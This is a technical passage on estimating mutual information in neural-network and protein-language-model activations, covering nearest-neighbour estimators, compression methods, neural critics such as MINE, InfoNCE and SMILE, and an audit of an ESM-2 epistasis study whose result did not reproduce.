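In the paper's example, X is uniform between 0 and 1, and Y is X plus uniform noise of width η, so the mutual information is about ln(1/η) nats. With k = 1, getting the error down to 0.1 nats takes at least 900 samples if η is 0.001, and at least 900,000 if η is one in a million. These are minimums, and KSG needed considerably more samples in the paper's simulations.

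The cause is again the assumption of constant density. When Y almost equals X, the neighbours lie along a thin diagonal line, but the estimator spreads their probability over the whole square. Gao and colleagues correct this by fitting a smaller, tilted box to the neighbours with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which points vary most. On noisy curves with 5,000 samples, the corrected estimate kept rising after KSG had levelled off. The correction assumes the relationship is nearly straight within each neighbourhood. It also needs at least as many neighbours as dimensions, because otherwise the tilted box has no volume. This makes it hard to use on wide layers.

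A neural network layer usually depends strongly on its input, because it is computed from that input with little or no noise. This remains a problem for KSG after the activations are compressed. If a code has four independent coordinates with variance 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, it carries 18.4 nats of information about its noiseless version. KSG with k = 1 would need at least 90 million samples to measure this to within 0.1 nats.

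### High dimension

In high dimensions, a point's nearest neighbour is far away and hardly closer than any other point. For example, if points are normally distributed with variance 1 in each of 1,000 dimensions, the distance between two random points averages about 45, with a standard deviation of only 1.

When the variables have many dimensions, a neighbourhood spans most of the data's range in each dimension. If samples are uniform in a cube, a smaller cube that holds one sample in 5,000 must have a side $5000^{-1/d}$ times the full range, where $d$ is the total number of dimensions of both variables.

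| Dimensions of each variable | Side of the neighbourhood, as a share of the full range |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4% |
| 4 | 34% |
| 8 | 59% |
| 784 | 99.5% |

The density can be close to constant over such a region only if it is constant almost everywhere. Coordinates unrelated to the dependence also affect which points count as neighbours. The counts are then close to those for independent variables, so KSG tends to underestimate the mutual information.

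The table is a worst case, because real data rarely fill all their dimensions. But it also shows that reducing each variable to eight dimensions would not be enough if the codes filled all eight evenly.

### Compressing each variable separately

Mutual information does not change under invertible transformations, so a lossless code preserves it. Butakov and colleagues compress each variable with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input from a short code, and then estimate the entropies of the codes.

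They tested this on artificial images fully determined by two or four numbers, so they knew the true information. The next table gives the mean squared errors for 5,000 images of blurred spots, each described by two numbers. They used PCA for the compressed estimates in the table.

| Image size (pixels) | Kozachenko–Leonenko | Weighted version | Weighted version after PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 9.7 | 29 | 1.87 |
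| 8 × 8 | 66 | 75 | 1.71 |
| 16 × 16 | Failed to run | Failed to run | 0.67 |

Compression helps a lot, but a mean squared error of 0.67 still means a typical error of about 0.8 nats, which is more than the 0.69 nats of information in a balanced yes-or-no label.

Butakov and colleagues then studied a small convolutional MNIST classifier with noise in every layer. They reduced the images to four dimensions with an autoencoder and each layer's activations to four with PCA. The estimates rose and fell several times during training, with no clear large-scale compression phase. The first fall coincided with a faster drop in the training loss. The four-dimensional code probably loses some information about the image. The researchers argue that 3 to 10 dimensions are enough for the main features, but they cite an estimate that MNIST images have about 12 or 13 underlying dimensions.

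Sakamoto and Sato used the same method in their 2025 study of grokking (a late, sudden improvement on unseen data) and neural collapse. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 200 units on 1,000 MNIST images and averaged the results over five random starts. They wanted to estimate the information about the input that is superfluous for the label, which is the difference between two mutual informations. They again compressed the images with an autoencoder and the activations with PCA, each to four dimensions.

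Some of Sakamoto and Sato's estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity. They attribute this to estimating the entropies separately. An estimate of −0.5 nats must be at least 0.5 nats too low, so a negative estimate gives a minimum size for its error. The downward trend is better supported than the values. It appeared earlier when the penalty on large weights was stronger, and so did the declines in a kernel measure of dependence and in the directly measured variance within each class.

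### Compressing both variables together

Compressing two variables separately keeps what is prominent in each, which may not be what they share. If two activations had thousands of unrelated coordinates and one strongly related pair, separate compression would probably drop that pair. Gowri, Lun and colleagues (2024) address this in *Approximating mutual information of high-dimensional variables using learned representations* with a method called latent mutual information. They train an encoder for each variable so that its eight-dimensional code can reconstruct both variables. They fit the encoders on half of the sample, then use KSG to estimate the information between the codes on the other half.

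The first test of latent mutual information used normally distributed data with 10 to 5,000 dimensions per variable, of which one to nine carried the dependence. With 2,000 samples and at most 2 bits of true information, KSG and two critic-based estimators failed almost completely above 100 dimensions. Latent mutual information was stable up to 5,000 dimensions when the dependence had few dimensions, and it was the most accurate method in 83% of the settings.

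Another test measured how many samples each method needed to get within 0.1 bits of a true value of 1 bit when a single dimension carried the dependence. With 13 or more dimensions, KSG did not get that close with any sample size up to 10,000. Latent mutual information needed at most about 4,000 samples in up to 50 dimensions. But when every dimension carried part of the dependence, latent mutual information lost its advantage, even with a looser tolerance of 0.4 bits.

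These datasets suited the method in one respect, because the procedure filled about half of the remaining coordinates with copies of the dependent ones. With 5,000 dimensions and one dependent dimension, some 2,500 coordinates carried the same signal. An encoder that minimizes reconstruction error will easily find such a signal, but in a language model, the variation related to a behaviour might be a tiny part of the activation.

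Gowri and colleagues also tested real data with known mutual information. They drew pairs of correlated binary labels and replaced each label with a random item of that class. The items were either MNIST images of 0s and 1s or proteins from two species, with each protein represented by an embedding, the vector of 1,024 numbers that the protein language model ProtTrans5 produces from its sequence. Each type of data gave 200 test sets with true values between 0 and 1 bit. Latent mutual information estimates were close to the true values. KSG on the uncompressed vectors ranked the sets well within each data type, but its estimates were too low by different amounts for images and proteins, so they can't be compared between the two. The test is fairly easy for a compression method, since a simple linear classifier could identify the labels with over 98% accuracy.

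The embeddings of interacting proteins shared an estimated 2.8 bits of information for ligands and their receptors, and 0.8 bits for kinases (enzymes that modify other proteins) and their targets. When the pairs were shuffled, the mean estimate and its standard deviation over 20 runs were both below 0.05 bits, so chance pairing does not explain either result.

They also tested whether the estimated densities could pick out interacting pairs among 170 proteins held back from training. The average scores were 0.87 for kinases and 0.74 for ligands, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This confirms that the embeddings contain information about both types of interaction. They write that ligand pairs were easier to predict, which would agree with the estimates, but the reported scores are higher for kinases. The test therefore doesn't show which type of interaction the embeddings contain more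 information about.

### Why a code can still give too high an estimate

Let $Z_X$ be a code computed from X alone and $Z_Y$ a code computed from Y alone. Applying the data-processing inequality to each in turn gives

$$I(Z_X;Z_Y) \le I(X;Z_Y) \le I(X;Y).$$

Compression cannot increase the true information, but a finite-sample estimate from compressed data can still exceed I(X;Y) because of random variation or bias in the estimator.

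Overfitting is a more serious risk when the encoders are trained on both variables together. Suppose X and Y are independent activations with 1,000 dimensions each, and there are 500 samples. With more dimensions than samples, some weighted sum of the coordinates of X will match almost any list of 500 numbers exactly, including one taken from Y. The two codes would then be perfectly correlated on these samples, and KSG would give its ceiling of about 5 nats when the true mutual information is zero. Gowri and colleagues split their data to prevent this. Separate autoencoders are trained without the pairing, so they cannot create a false dependence in this way, though they are more likely to miss a real one.

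### How compression can create a false trend

Butakov and colleagues prove that PCA can discard any amount of the information one variable carries about another. PCA keeps the directions with the most variance, which may be unrelated to the other variable. For the same reason, an estimate made after PCA could show a trend during training when the true information is constant.

Suppose a layer has two independent units. The first has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to some property Y. The second has a correlation of 0.9 with Y, which corresponds to 0.83 nats of mutual information if the variables are jointly normal. If the second unit's standard deviation is 0.5, a one-dimensional PCA code keeps only the first unit and contains no information about Y. If training raises the second unit's standard deviation to 2, the code keeps that unit instead and contains 0.83 nats. A plot of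 these values would suggest that the layer had learned about Y, although rescaling a unit does not change its information. If the second unit shrank instead, the plot would suggest compression. Comparisons between layers can mislead in the same way, because each layer has its own code, which may lose a different amount of information.

For activations with added noise of variance σ², Butakov and colleagues give a limit on this loss. If PCA keeps m of n dimensions, and λ is the variance of the first discarded component before the noise, then the loss is at most

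$$\frac{n-m}{2}\ln\!\left(1+\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\right).$$

For a layer of 200 units reduced to four, the limit on the loss is 68 nats when λ equals the noise variance. Guaranteeing a loss below 0.1 nats would require λ to be about a thousandth of the noise variance. The actual loss may be much smaller than the limit, but the formula can't rule out a false trend in such a layer.

Neural collapse could change how much information PCA discards in the experiment by Sakamoto and Sato. When ten classes collapse completely, their averages spread out equally in nine directions, so four principal components keep only 4/9 of the variance between them. Earlier in training, the variance is distributed differently, so PCA may discard a different amount of information. In some runs, the estimated information also fell slightly later than the kernel measure, and the estimator could have caused this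 delay.

An example from biology shows that the problem also affects comparisons between two estimates. Gowri and colleagues asked whether a stem cell's current gene activity determines its future, apart from chance. If so, a cell's gene activity on day 2 should share at least as much information with its sister's descendants on day 6 as two groups of day-6 descendants share with each other. They estimated 0.31 bits for the first quantity and 0.98 bits for the second, and concluded that something besides gene activity and chance affects a cell's future. But compressing the data can only reduce the information they share, so the first quantity could be well above 0.31 bits. Earlier studies had reached the same conclusion by other means, which makes it more credible than the two estimates alone would.

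### When activations are simple enough

The case for compression is that many high-dimensional variables depend on each other in a simple way. In *Mutual Information Can Be Estimated when Undersampled Data Have Low-Dimensional Latent Structure*, Abdelaleem, Martini and Nemenman argue that neural-network critics sometimes succeed for the same reason, since they implicitly project the data onto a few dimensions.

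A compressed code needs only enough dimensions to capture the dependence between the two variables, which can be far fewer than the activations have. For a label with K classes, the class probabilities given the activation preserve all of the activation's information about the label, and they can be specified with K − 1 numbers. A yes-or-no label therefore needs only a one-dimensional code, however wide the layer is, although finding that code amounts to training a very good classifier. By contrast, two neighbouring layers may share almost all their information, so their codes could need nearly as many dimensions as the activations.

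Standard methods for measuring the dimension of a dataset do not answer this question, because they measure all the variation in the activations, including variation unrelated to the other variable. *Mutual Information and Task-Relevant Latent Dimensionality* (Gulati, Abdelaleem and colleagues, 2026) points out that they are also unreliable on small or noisy samples. With realistic amounts of data, many of these methods give estimates that level off at around six or seven dimensions, and with noise the estimates tend to follow the number of measured coordinates.

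Gulati and colleagues instead increase the size of the code until the estimated information stops rising. In one test, they generated two sets of 500 measurements from four hidden dimensions with 2 bits of shared information. The estimate correctly levelled off at a code size of four. The result also depends on the type of critic. A common design that only multiplies the two codes together needed five dimensions in this test and many more than the true number in a harder one.

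They also propose a shortcut that requires only one large code. It uses the singular values $s_i$ of the covariance between the two codes, which measure how strongly the codes vary together in each direction:

$$d_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i s_i\right)^2}{\sum_i s_i^2}.$$

Four equal singular values and 60 zeros give an estimate of exactly 4 dimensions. If the 60 zeros are replaced with values 1% as large as the first four, the estimate rises to 5.3. In the tests with 500 measurements, about 1,000 samples were enough to recover the correct number. The method also found two dimensions in videos of a single pendulum and four in videos of a double pendulum, matching the physics. It failed when each dimension carried too little information or the sample was too small.

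For a nearest-neighbour estimate of a layer, the corresponding test repeats the calculation with codes of, say, 2, 4, 8 and 16 dimensions. If the estimate keeps rising beyond four dimensions, the four-dimensional code was losing information. A plateau could mean that the code captures the whole dependence, but it could also mean that KSG has reached its ceiling or that the extra dimensions have made neighbours less informative. Repeating the test with more samples helps distinguish these explanations, and Abdelaleem and colleagues describe a fuller protocol.

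A researcher can also build pairs of activations whose mutual information is known, as Gowri and colleagues did with images and proteins. For instance, one could draw correlated pairs of sentiment labels and replace each label with the activation for a random review of that sentiment. If the activations identify the labels reliably, the activation pairs have the same mutual information as the label pairs. An estimator that doesn't recover this value is unsuitable for that layer at that sample size. Even if it does, it could fail to detect a dependence that is harder to read from the activations than sentiment.

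## Neural estimators on protein language models

A trained critic doesn't need bins or a separate compression step, because training finds the features that two variables share. This makes critics attractive for activations with thousands of numbers. Protein research provides a well-documented example of what can go wrong. *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) measured whether a protein language model loses information about complex combinations of mutations in its later layers. The first run suggested that it does, but most of the effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the measurement with the same code, data and random seeds. A month later, *When Can You Trust Neural Critics?* (Rahimimovassagh, Karwowski and Yousefi, 2026) audited the method.

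### From scores to a lower bound

A critic gives each pair (x, y) a score T(x, y). The formula that turns these scores into a lower bound on the mutual information comes from Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan:

$$I(X;Y) \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}\big[e^{T}\big].$$

The first term is the average score of matched pairs. The second term penalizes high scores on mismatched pairs, which combine the x of one pair with the y of another. The bound equals the mutual information when the score is $\ln \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)p(y)}$ plus any constant.

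In the film-review example, the feature and the verdict agree in 80% of matched pairs and in 50% of mismatched ones. The table shows the bound for four possible critics.

| Score if they agree | Score if they disagree | First term | Second term | Bound (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| 0.47 | −0.92 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0 | 4.00 | 4.31 | −0.31 |

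The third critic is optimal, and its bound equals the true value. The last critic makes the difference between agreement and disagreement too large, so its bound is negative. A badly fitted critic can therefore give a negative estimate, even though mutual information is never negative.

Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018), in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, used a neural network as the critic and called the method MINE. At each training step, MINE draws a batch of matched pairs, shuffles one side to create mismatched pairs, computes the bound from the batch averages and adjusts the network to raise the bound. Belghazi and colleagues proved that the estimate converges to the true value, given a suitable network and enough data. In their tests with pairs of 20-dimensional normal variables, MINE was clearly more accurate than KSG.

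*On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (Poole, Ozair and colleagues, 2019) points out that a MINE estimate from a finite sample is neither an upper nor a lower bound on mutual information. An imperfect critic makes the estimate too low. But the formula also subtracts the logarithm of a sample average, which is too low on average, and this error makes the estimate too high. A critic can also memorize its training pairs, so researchers usually compute the final score on held-out pairs.

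### InfoNCE and its ceiling

InfoNCE, from *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), works like a multiple-choice test. For each x in a batch of K pairs, the critic scores all K values of y, only one of which is the true partner. The estimate is

$$\hat I = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \ln \frac{e^{T(x_i,y_i)}}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{T(x_i,y_j)}}.$$

The sum in the denominator includes the numerator, and its other terms are positive. The fraction therefore cannot exceed K, so the estimate cannot exceed ln K. With a batch of 128 pairs, the limit is 4.85 nats, or 7 bits. A critic that always picks the right partner with complete confidence would reach this limit.

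Poole and colleagues proved that the expected value of InfoNCE is a lower bound on mutual information for any critic. Its estimates also vary much less than MINE's, but they are far too low when the true information is above the ceiling set by the batch size. When Abdelaleem and colleagues generated data with 8 bits of mutual information and used batches of 128, the estimates stayed near 7 bits however many samples they added.

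*A Mutual Information Perspective on Combining Sample-Wise and Feature-Wise Contrastive Learning* (2026) notes that raising the ceiling on the estimate takes a larger batch and substantial computing resources. Each additional nat requires a batch 2.7 times as large and 7.4 times as many scores, since the critic scores every possible pair. To reduce computation, Poole and colleagues suggest training the critic on small batches and using a large batch only for the final estimate, since the best critic does not depend on the batch size.

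### SMILE and clipping

The second term of the Donsker–Varadhan formula averages exponentials, so a few pairs can dominate it. One mismatched pair with a score of 12 contributes as much as about 160,000 pairs with a score of 0. The estimate can change considerably depending on whether the sample includes such a pair.

Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, proposed SMILE to limit this effect. In the second term only, SMILE replaces scores above a threshold τ with τ and scores below −τ with −τ. If τ is 5, no pair can contribute more than $e^5$, or about 148. In one of their tests, SMILE's variance was nearly a hundred times smaller than that of NWJ, a close relative of MINE that omits the logarithm, and its bias was similar.

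Clipping removes the guarantee that the formula gives a lower bound. For example, if a critic ignores its input and gives every pair a score of 100, the original formula correctly gives 100 − 100 = 0. With τ at 5, the clipped formula gives 100 − 5 = 95 nats. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues note that training a critic to maximize the clipped formula would therefore reward useless scores. SMILE instead trains the critic to classify pairs as matched or mismatched and applies the clipped formula afterwards. Abdelaleem and colleagues found that SMILE still greatly overestimated the information with large samples when the true value was 8 bits.

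*A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets* (2024) compares the methods on normally distributed data. The table gives their mean squared errors in squared bits.

| True information (bits) | Donsker–Varadhan | MINE | InfoNCE | SMILE (τ = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 0.45 | 2.1 | 0.26 |
| 8 | 456 | 0.90 | 7.2 | 0.60 |
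| 10 | 10 million | 2.0 | 18.4 | 1.7 |

When the true mutual information is 2 bits, the choice of estimator hardly matters, but at 10 bits the unmodified formula gives useless estimates and InfoNCE is typically off by more than 4 bits. MINE avoids the worst errors here, partly because it uses a running average to steady its training. The ranking depends on the data. For images with high mutual information, MINE and NWJ did better than SMILE. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) also finds that no estimator is best everywhere. In many of its tests, compressing the data before training the critic improved the results.

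### Two limits on large estimates

Song and Ermon proved that the variance of some critic-based estimates grows exponentially with the true information. Suppose the critic is already perfect, so that $e^T$ equals the ratio $r = \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)p(y)}$. The average of r over all possible mismatched pairs is exactly 1, but its average over n sampled pairs varies:

$$\operatorname{Var}\!\left[\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i\right] \ge \frac{e^{I}-1}{n}.$$

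The variance of r is 1 less than the average of r over matched pairs. The average of ln r over matched pairs is the mutual information I, so by Jensen's inequality the average of r over those pairs is at least $e^I$.

For NWJ, which uses this average directly, the result holds at any sample size. With 128 mismatched pairs, the standard deviation is at least 0.12 nats if the true information is 1 nat, at least 1.07 nats if it is 5, and at least 13 nats if it is 10. For MINE, the theorem gives the same rate only in the limit of large samples, and only if r has finite variance. A less accurate critic may give estimates that vary less, but its bound is then looser. The theorem does not cover InfoNCE.

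A second result, by McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, applies to every estimator that offers a certain guarantee. Imagine a rule that takes N pairs and returns a lower bound on the mutual information, and suppose that this bound is correct with at least 99% probability for every possible distribution. McAllester and Stratos proved that for N of at least 50, whatever distribution the data come from, the rule returns at most

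$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}$$

with at least 96% probability. For 10,000 samples this is 23.4 nats.

The proof uses the fact that a sample without repeated values reveals little about how many values are possible. A variable with several times N² equally likely values will probably show no repeats in N draws, and so will a variable with infinitely many values. The first variable has an entropy of about 2 ln N plus a constant, and its mutual information with any other variable can't exceed that. A rule that has to be right in both cases therefore can't report a value above that limit.

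For the Donsker–Varadhan formula, McAllester and Stratos give a simpler argument that puts the limit lower, at ln N. An event with probability 1/N has at least a one in four chance of not appearing in N samples. If the critic's highest score is F, mismatched pairs missing from the sample could therefore add $e^F/N$ to the average in the second term. A bound that allows for this risk cannot exceed $F - \ln(e^F/N) = \ln N$.

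A large estimate can still be correct under both arguments, because their limits apply only to guarantees that hold for every distribution. An estimator that assumes some structure in the distribution can be accurate well above those limits. McAllester and Stratos proposed such an estimator, which has no guarantee but did well in their tests. They also found an error in the MINE paper, where Belghazi and colleagues derived a much smaller required sample size. The proof applied a standard inequality without accounting for the range of $e^T$, which grows exponentially with the range of $T$.

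### Mutations in ESM-2

Rahimimovassagh and colleagues studied whether ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, retains information about epistasis, which means that the effect of one mutation depends on others. The version they used has 30 layers, with 640 units for each amino acid in the sequence. For example, if two mutations each lower a protein's fitness by 1 but together lower it by 5, the additional 3 is a second-order interaction. Third- and fourth-order interactions are effects of three or four mutations that smaller combinations cannot explain.

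The fitness data came from GB1, a small protein domain that binds antibodies. Earlier experiments had measured 149,361 of the 160,000 possible variants at four positions. If we choose one alternative amino acid for each position, there are 16 combinations of original and mutated positions, which the researchers call a cube. For each cube, they computed an interaction coefficient for all 15 subsets of positions. With only two positions, the coefficient for the pair would be

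$$\frac{f_{\text{neither}} - f_{\text{first}} - f_{\text{second}} + f_{\text{both}}}{4},$$

where f is the fitness. They then put ESM-2's activations through the same formula in place of the fitness values. This gave a vector of 2,560 numbers, 640 for each of the four positions. A MINE critic estimated how strongly this vector depended on the fitness coefficient across 8,210 cubes. They used 7,352 cubes for training, 245 to decide when to stop and 613 for the final score.

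At first, the researchers used one critic for all subsets of the same order. Its score stayed high even after they mismatched the cubes, because typical coefficients differed between subsets and the critic could tell the subsets apart. They therefore trained a separate critic for each subset, for a total of 1,395 critics across 31 layers (counting the input embedding) and three random seeds.

To measure loss with depth, the researchers divided each subset's score in the last layer by its highest score in any layer. This ratio, called retention, averaged 0.960 for first-order interactions, 0.971 for second-order, 0.910 for third-order and 0.808 for fourth-order. The average for the two higher orders was 0.107 below the average for the two lower orders. This gap grew to 0.184 when the researchers removed all cubes with the amino acid leucine at position 41, so the pattern seemed robust.

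### The rerun

They then retrained all 1,395 critics with the same code, data, split and seeds, and the contrast shrank to −0.017. They also rescored the new critics using two other ways of forming mismatched pairs, and one of these changed the sign of the contrast.

| Interaction order | Original run | Rerun, same pairing | Rerun, reordered first | Rerun, random pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.960 | 0.933 | 0.951 | 0.912 |
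| 2 | 0.971 | 0.963 | 0.953 | 0.967 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.908 | 0.961 | 0.960 |
| 4 | 0.808 | 0.955 | 0.922 | 0.948 |
| Contrast | −0.107 | −0.017 | −0.011 | +0.015 |

The original method kept the test cubes in their stored order and paired each activation with the coefficient a fixed number of places later. The second method shuffled the cubes first, and the third drew the mismatched pairs at random. The last three columns use the same trained critics.

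There is only one fourth-order subset, so its retention makes up half of the higher-order average. That retention rose from 0.808 to 0.955 between runs, which accounts for about 0.07 of the 0.09 change in the contrast.

Only 23% of the critics stopped at the same training step in both runs. Critics' scores differed between runs by 0.081 nats on average and by 0.688 nats at most. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues concluded that they had no robust evidence of a selective loss of higher-order information. They also had no evidence of equal retention, since one rerun is not enough to establish which result is more typical.

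### Where the variation comes from

In the audit, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues separated three sources of variation in the raw scores.

| Change | Effect on a critic's score |
|---|---|
| Different seed, same run | Standard deviation of 0.07 to 0.15 nats, depending on the order |
| Same seed, different run | Average change close to zero, with a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.13 nats |
| Same critic, cubes reordered before pairing | Average increase of 0.30 to 0.35 nats |

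Repeating a run with the same seed therefore changed the scores almost as much as choosing a new seed. Neither run tended to score higher than the other.

The effect of pairing was larger and nearly always in the same direction. With the original pairing, MINE scores averaged about 70% of those from the other methods. Cubes stored close together can be similar, so some of the pairs meant to be mismatched may still have been partly matched. That would raise the second term of the formula and lower the estimate. If the reduction were the same 30% at every layer, it would cancel in the retention ratio, but the change of sign shows that it did not cancel completely.

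The researchers also retrained the critic whose score differed most between runs, from −0.064 in the first to +0.623 in the second. With identical code, inputs and seed, it scored −0.064 on a computer with an older Nvidia V100 graphics processor and +0.623 on one with a newer H100. A second attempt on each computer reproduced that machine's score.

Different processors can round the same calculation slightly differently, and training may amplify such differences. But the two computers also differed in other ways, and nobody had recorded which processors the two full runs used. This case was also the most extreme of 1,395, so it is weak evidence of the typical effect of hardware. Still, it shows that a critic's score may not be reproducible on another machine, even with a fixed seed.

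Much of the contrast's instability came from how retention is calculated. The highest of 31 noisy scores is usually too high, so retention tends to be too low even if nothing is lost. The bias is worse when scores are noisier or weaker. In the first run, fourth-order scores had a standard deviation of 0.154 nats across seeds and were about 0.66 nats in the last layer. If the true score were 0.66 in every layer, errors were independent between layers and each score was an average over three seeds, measured retention would be about 0.78. For first-order interactions, the same calculation gives about 0.92. Errors in neighbouring layers may well be correlated, which would reduce the bias, but noise alone could produce a gap like the one in the first run.

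The audit therefore added a second statistic that does not take a maximum. It is the average lower-order score minus the average higher-order score in the last layer. Relative to its mean, this difference varied far less across seeds than the retention contrast did, partly because its mean is further from zero. For MINE, the three seeds gave 0.209, 0.143 and 0.284 nats, so the sign was stable but the largest value was about twice the smallest.

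The new statistic also differs in that it compares the amounts of information in one layer and doesn't measure how much is lost with depth. In the original study, the researchers warned against comparing raw scores between subsets because the critics were not calibrated for absolute amounts. That warning applies to this statistic too.

### Changing the estimator

The next experiment replaced MINE with InfoNCE, SMILE and a version of the Donsker–Varadhan formula that clips scores in both terms. The layers, subsets, cubes and seeds stayed the same. The table shows the new statistic in nats. A positive value means lower-order scores were higher.

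| Estimator | Seed 11 | Seed 23 | Seed 37 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINE | 0.209 | 0.143 | 0.284 |
| InfoNCE | −0.116 | 0.041 | 0.091 |
| SMILE | 0.225 | 0.235 | 0.172 |
| Clipped in both terms | 0.204 | 0.134 | 0.172 |

The sign of the InfoNCE estimate depended on the seed, and a second run gave the same sign for each seed as the first. InfoNCE had passed the researchers' tests on strong artificial signals, which rules out a general failure to detect dependence. The batch-size ceiling is also an unlikely explanation, since the other methods' scores were only around 1 nat.

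The other three estimators agreed on the sign, and all gave scores about 30% lower with the original pairing than with the alternatives. They are all based on the Donsker–Varadhan formula, so they may share errors. SMILE gave higher information estimates than MINE for every interaction order, but without a known true value, this does not show that it is more accurate.

Changing the estimator did not rescue the original question. With the retention contrast, SMILE gave −0.043, −0.032 and +0.010 for the three seeds.

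### How much the theorems explain

In the audit's abstract, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues state that the variance of variational estimators grows exponentially with the true information "regardless of estimator family". This goes beyond the theorems they cite. Song and Ermon's result covers estimators like MINE and NWJ with a perfect critic, and McAllester and Stratos's result concerns guaranteed lower bounds, not variance. In the main text, Rahimimovassagh and colleagues acknowledge that McAllester and Stratos's theorem does not predict variation across retrained critics, and that they did not test it quantitatively.

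Neither limit appears to have been the main problem. With 7,352 training cubes, McAllester and Stratos's formula allows guaranteed bounds of up to 22.8 nats, far more than the scores of around 1 nat. For a true value of 1 nat and 613 mismatched pairs, the expression in Song and Ermon's theorem gives a minimum standard deviation of about 0.05 nats. Most of the variation across seeds was well above that.

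Song and Ermon's theorem also describes what happens when one critic is evaluated on a new sample of test pairs. In the protein study, every critic for a given subset and layer was evaluated on the same test cubes, and the seeds changed only the training. Sampling noise could still affect the critics indirectly through their training batches, but the theorem doesn't quantify that effect.

MINE's scores varied most where they were lowest, with a correlation of about −0.4 between score and spread. This is not the pattern that a simple reading of the theorem would suggest either. The researchers do not treat it as a test of the theorem, because a low score does not necessarily mean that the true information is low.

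### Artificial signals with a known answer

A stable estimate can still be wrong. To check the size of the estimates, the researchers generated artificial activations with 4,096 and 5,120 dimensions. These match the size of the data that two other protein language models, ProtT5 and ESM-1v, would provide. Each artificial activation was

$$R = g\,E\,u + \eta,$$

where E is a normally distributed number with variance 1, u is a fixed direction, g is the strength or gain of the signal, and η is independent noise with variance 1 in every dimension. Only the component along u carries information about E, so the true value is $\tfrac12\ln(1+g^2)$. This is 0.35 nats for a gain of 1.0 and 0.59 nats for a gain of 1.5. The numbers of training, validation and test samples were the same as for GB1.

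A blind critic received all the dimensions and had to find the signal itself. A control critic received only the component of R along the true direction u. The table shows the share of the true information that each critic recovered, averaged over three repetitions.

| Critic | 4,096 dimensions, gain 1.0 | 4,096 dimensions, gain 1.5 | 5,120 dimensions, gain 1.0 | 5,120 dimensions, gain 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
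| MINE, blind | 12% | 24% | 11% | 20% |
| SMILE, blind | 11% | 26% | 13% | 20% |
| Clipped in both terms, blind | 10% | 29% | 14% | 22% |
| Control, given the direction | 94% | 99% | 108% | 93% |

The blind critics were stable across seeds and ranked the signals correctly, but they missed at least 70% of the information. To pass the test, a critic's estimate had to exceed its no-signal estimate by 0.05 nats in every repetition. All the blind critics passed at the higher gain, but at the lower gain each fell short in at least one repetition at both sizes, even though 0.05 nats is about a seventh of the true value.

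Underestimation on this scale also affects comparisons, because the critics missed a larger share of the weaker signal. If a layer's signal dropped from a gain of 1.5 to 1.0, the layer would keep 59% of its information, but the MINE scores at 4,096 dimensions would suggest only 30%. The original study had checked that MINE ranked different levels of retention correctly at ESM-2's 2,560 dimensions, but a correct ranking does not guarantee that the differences are the right size.

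The control shows that the signal can be measured once its direction is known. It does not show why the blind critics failed, because the control critic had both the right direction and one input instead of thousands. A test with several intermediate numbers of dimensions would help to separate these explanations, but the researchers did not run one. Another option would be to give a critic all 5,120 inputs but start its training from the true direction.

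A calculation suggests that the sample itself was large enough. One can estimate u without prior knowledge by multiplying each training activation by its value of E and averaging the results. With 7,352 samples, 5,120 dimensions and a gain of 1.5, the component along this estimated direction should carry about 0.50 nats, or 85% of the true information. This works because the artificial signal is linear and the method estimates only linear dependence. A neural critic can represent many other kinds of dependence, so it can fit noise more easily when the sample is small.

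The experiment used no activations from ProtT5 or ESM-1v, so it is not evidence about what those models represent. Its result applies to these critics with this number of samples and dimensions.

### A linear comparison

The researchers also used ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights, to predict the interaction coefficients from the real activations. For a fixed data split, it has an exact solution and its training involves no randomness. They measured its success on the test cubes with R², the share of the variation in the coefficients that the prediction explains.

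| Interaction order | ESM-2 | ESM-1v | ProtT5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.983 | 0.991 | 0.983 |
| 2 | 0.962 | 0.974 | 0.961 |
| 3 | 0.914 | 0.934 | 0.919 |
| 4 | 0.824 | 0.853 | 0.846 |

These values are averages over all layers after the input embedding. In the embedding itself, R² was about 0.48 for first-order interactions and zero for the rest. With mismatched pairs, R² never exceeded 0.006 in the cells the researchers checked.

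This result confirms that the activations of all three models contain information about interactions of every order, and that a linear method can recover it. Like the MINE and SMILE scores, it ranks lower orders above higher ones. The decline at higher orders may partly reflect the fitness data, because measurement noise could be a larger share of the higher-order coefficients. The test cubes also share variants and amino acids with the training cubes, so the regression may not predict well for amino acids it has not seen.

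The researchers do not treat R² as another estimate of mutual information. R² is a proportion and measures only linear prediction, while mutual information is an amount in nats. A high R² shows that a dependence exists, but a low R² could mean that the dependence is nonlinear.

If the coefficients are normally distributed, R² implies that the activation carries at least $-\tfrac12\ln(1-R^2)$ nats of information about them. For first-order interactions in ESM-2, this minimum is 2.0 nats, but the average MINE score in the last layer was 1.0. Abdelaleem and colleagues recommend this kind of comparison because a critic that does worse than a linear method is missing structure in the data. The gap here suggests that MINE substantially underestimated the information in the real activations too, although that depends on how close the coefficients are to a normal distribution.

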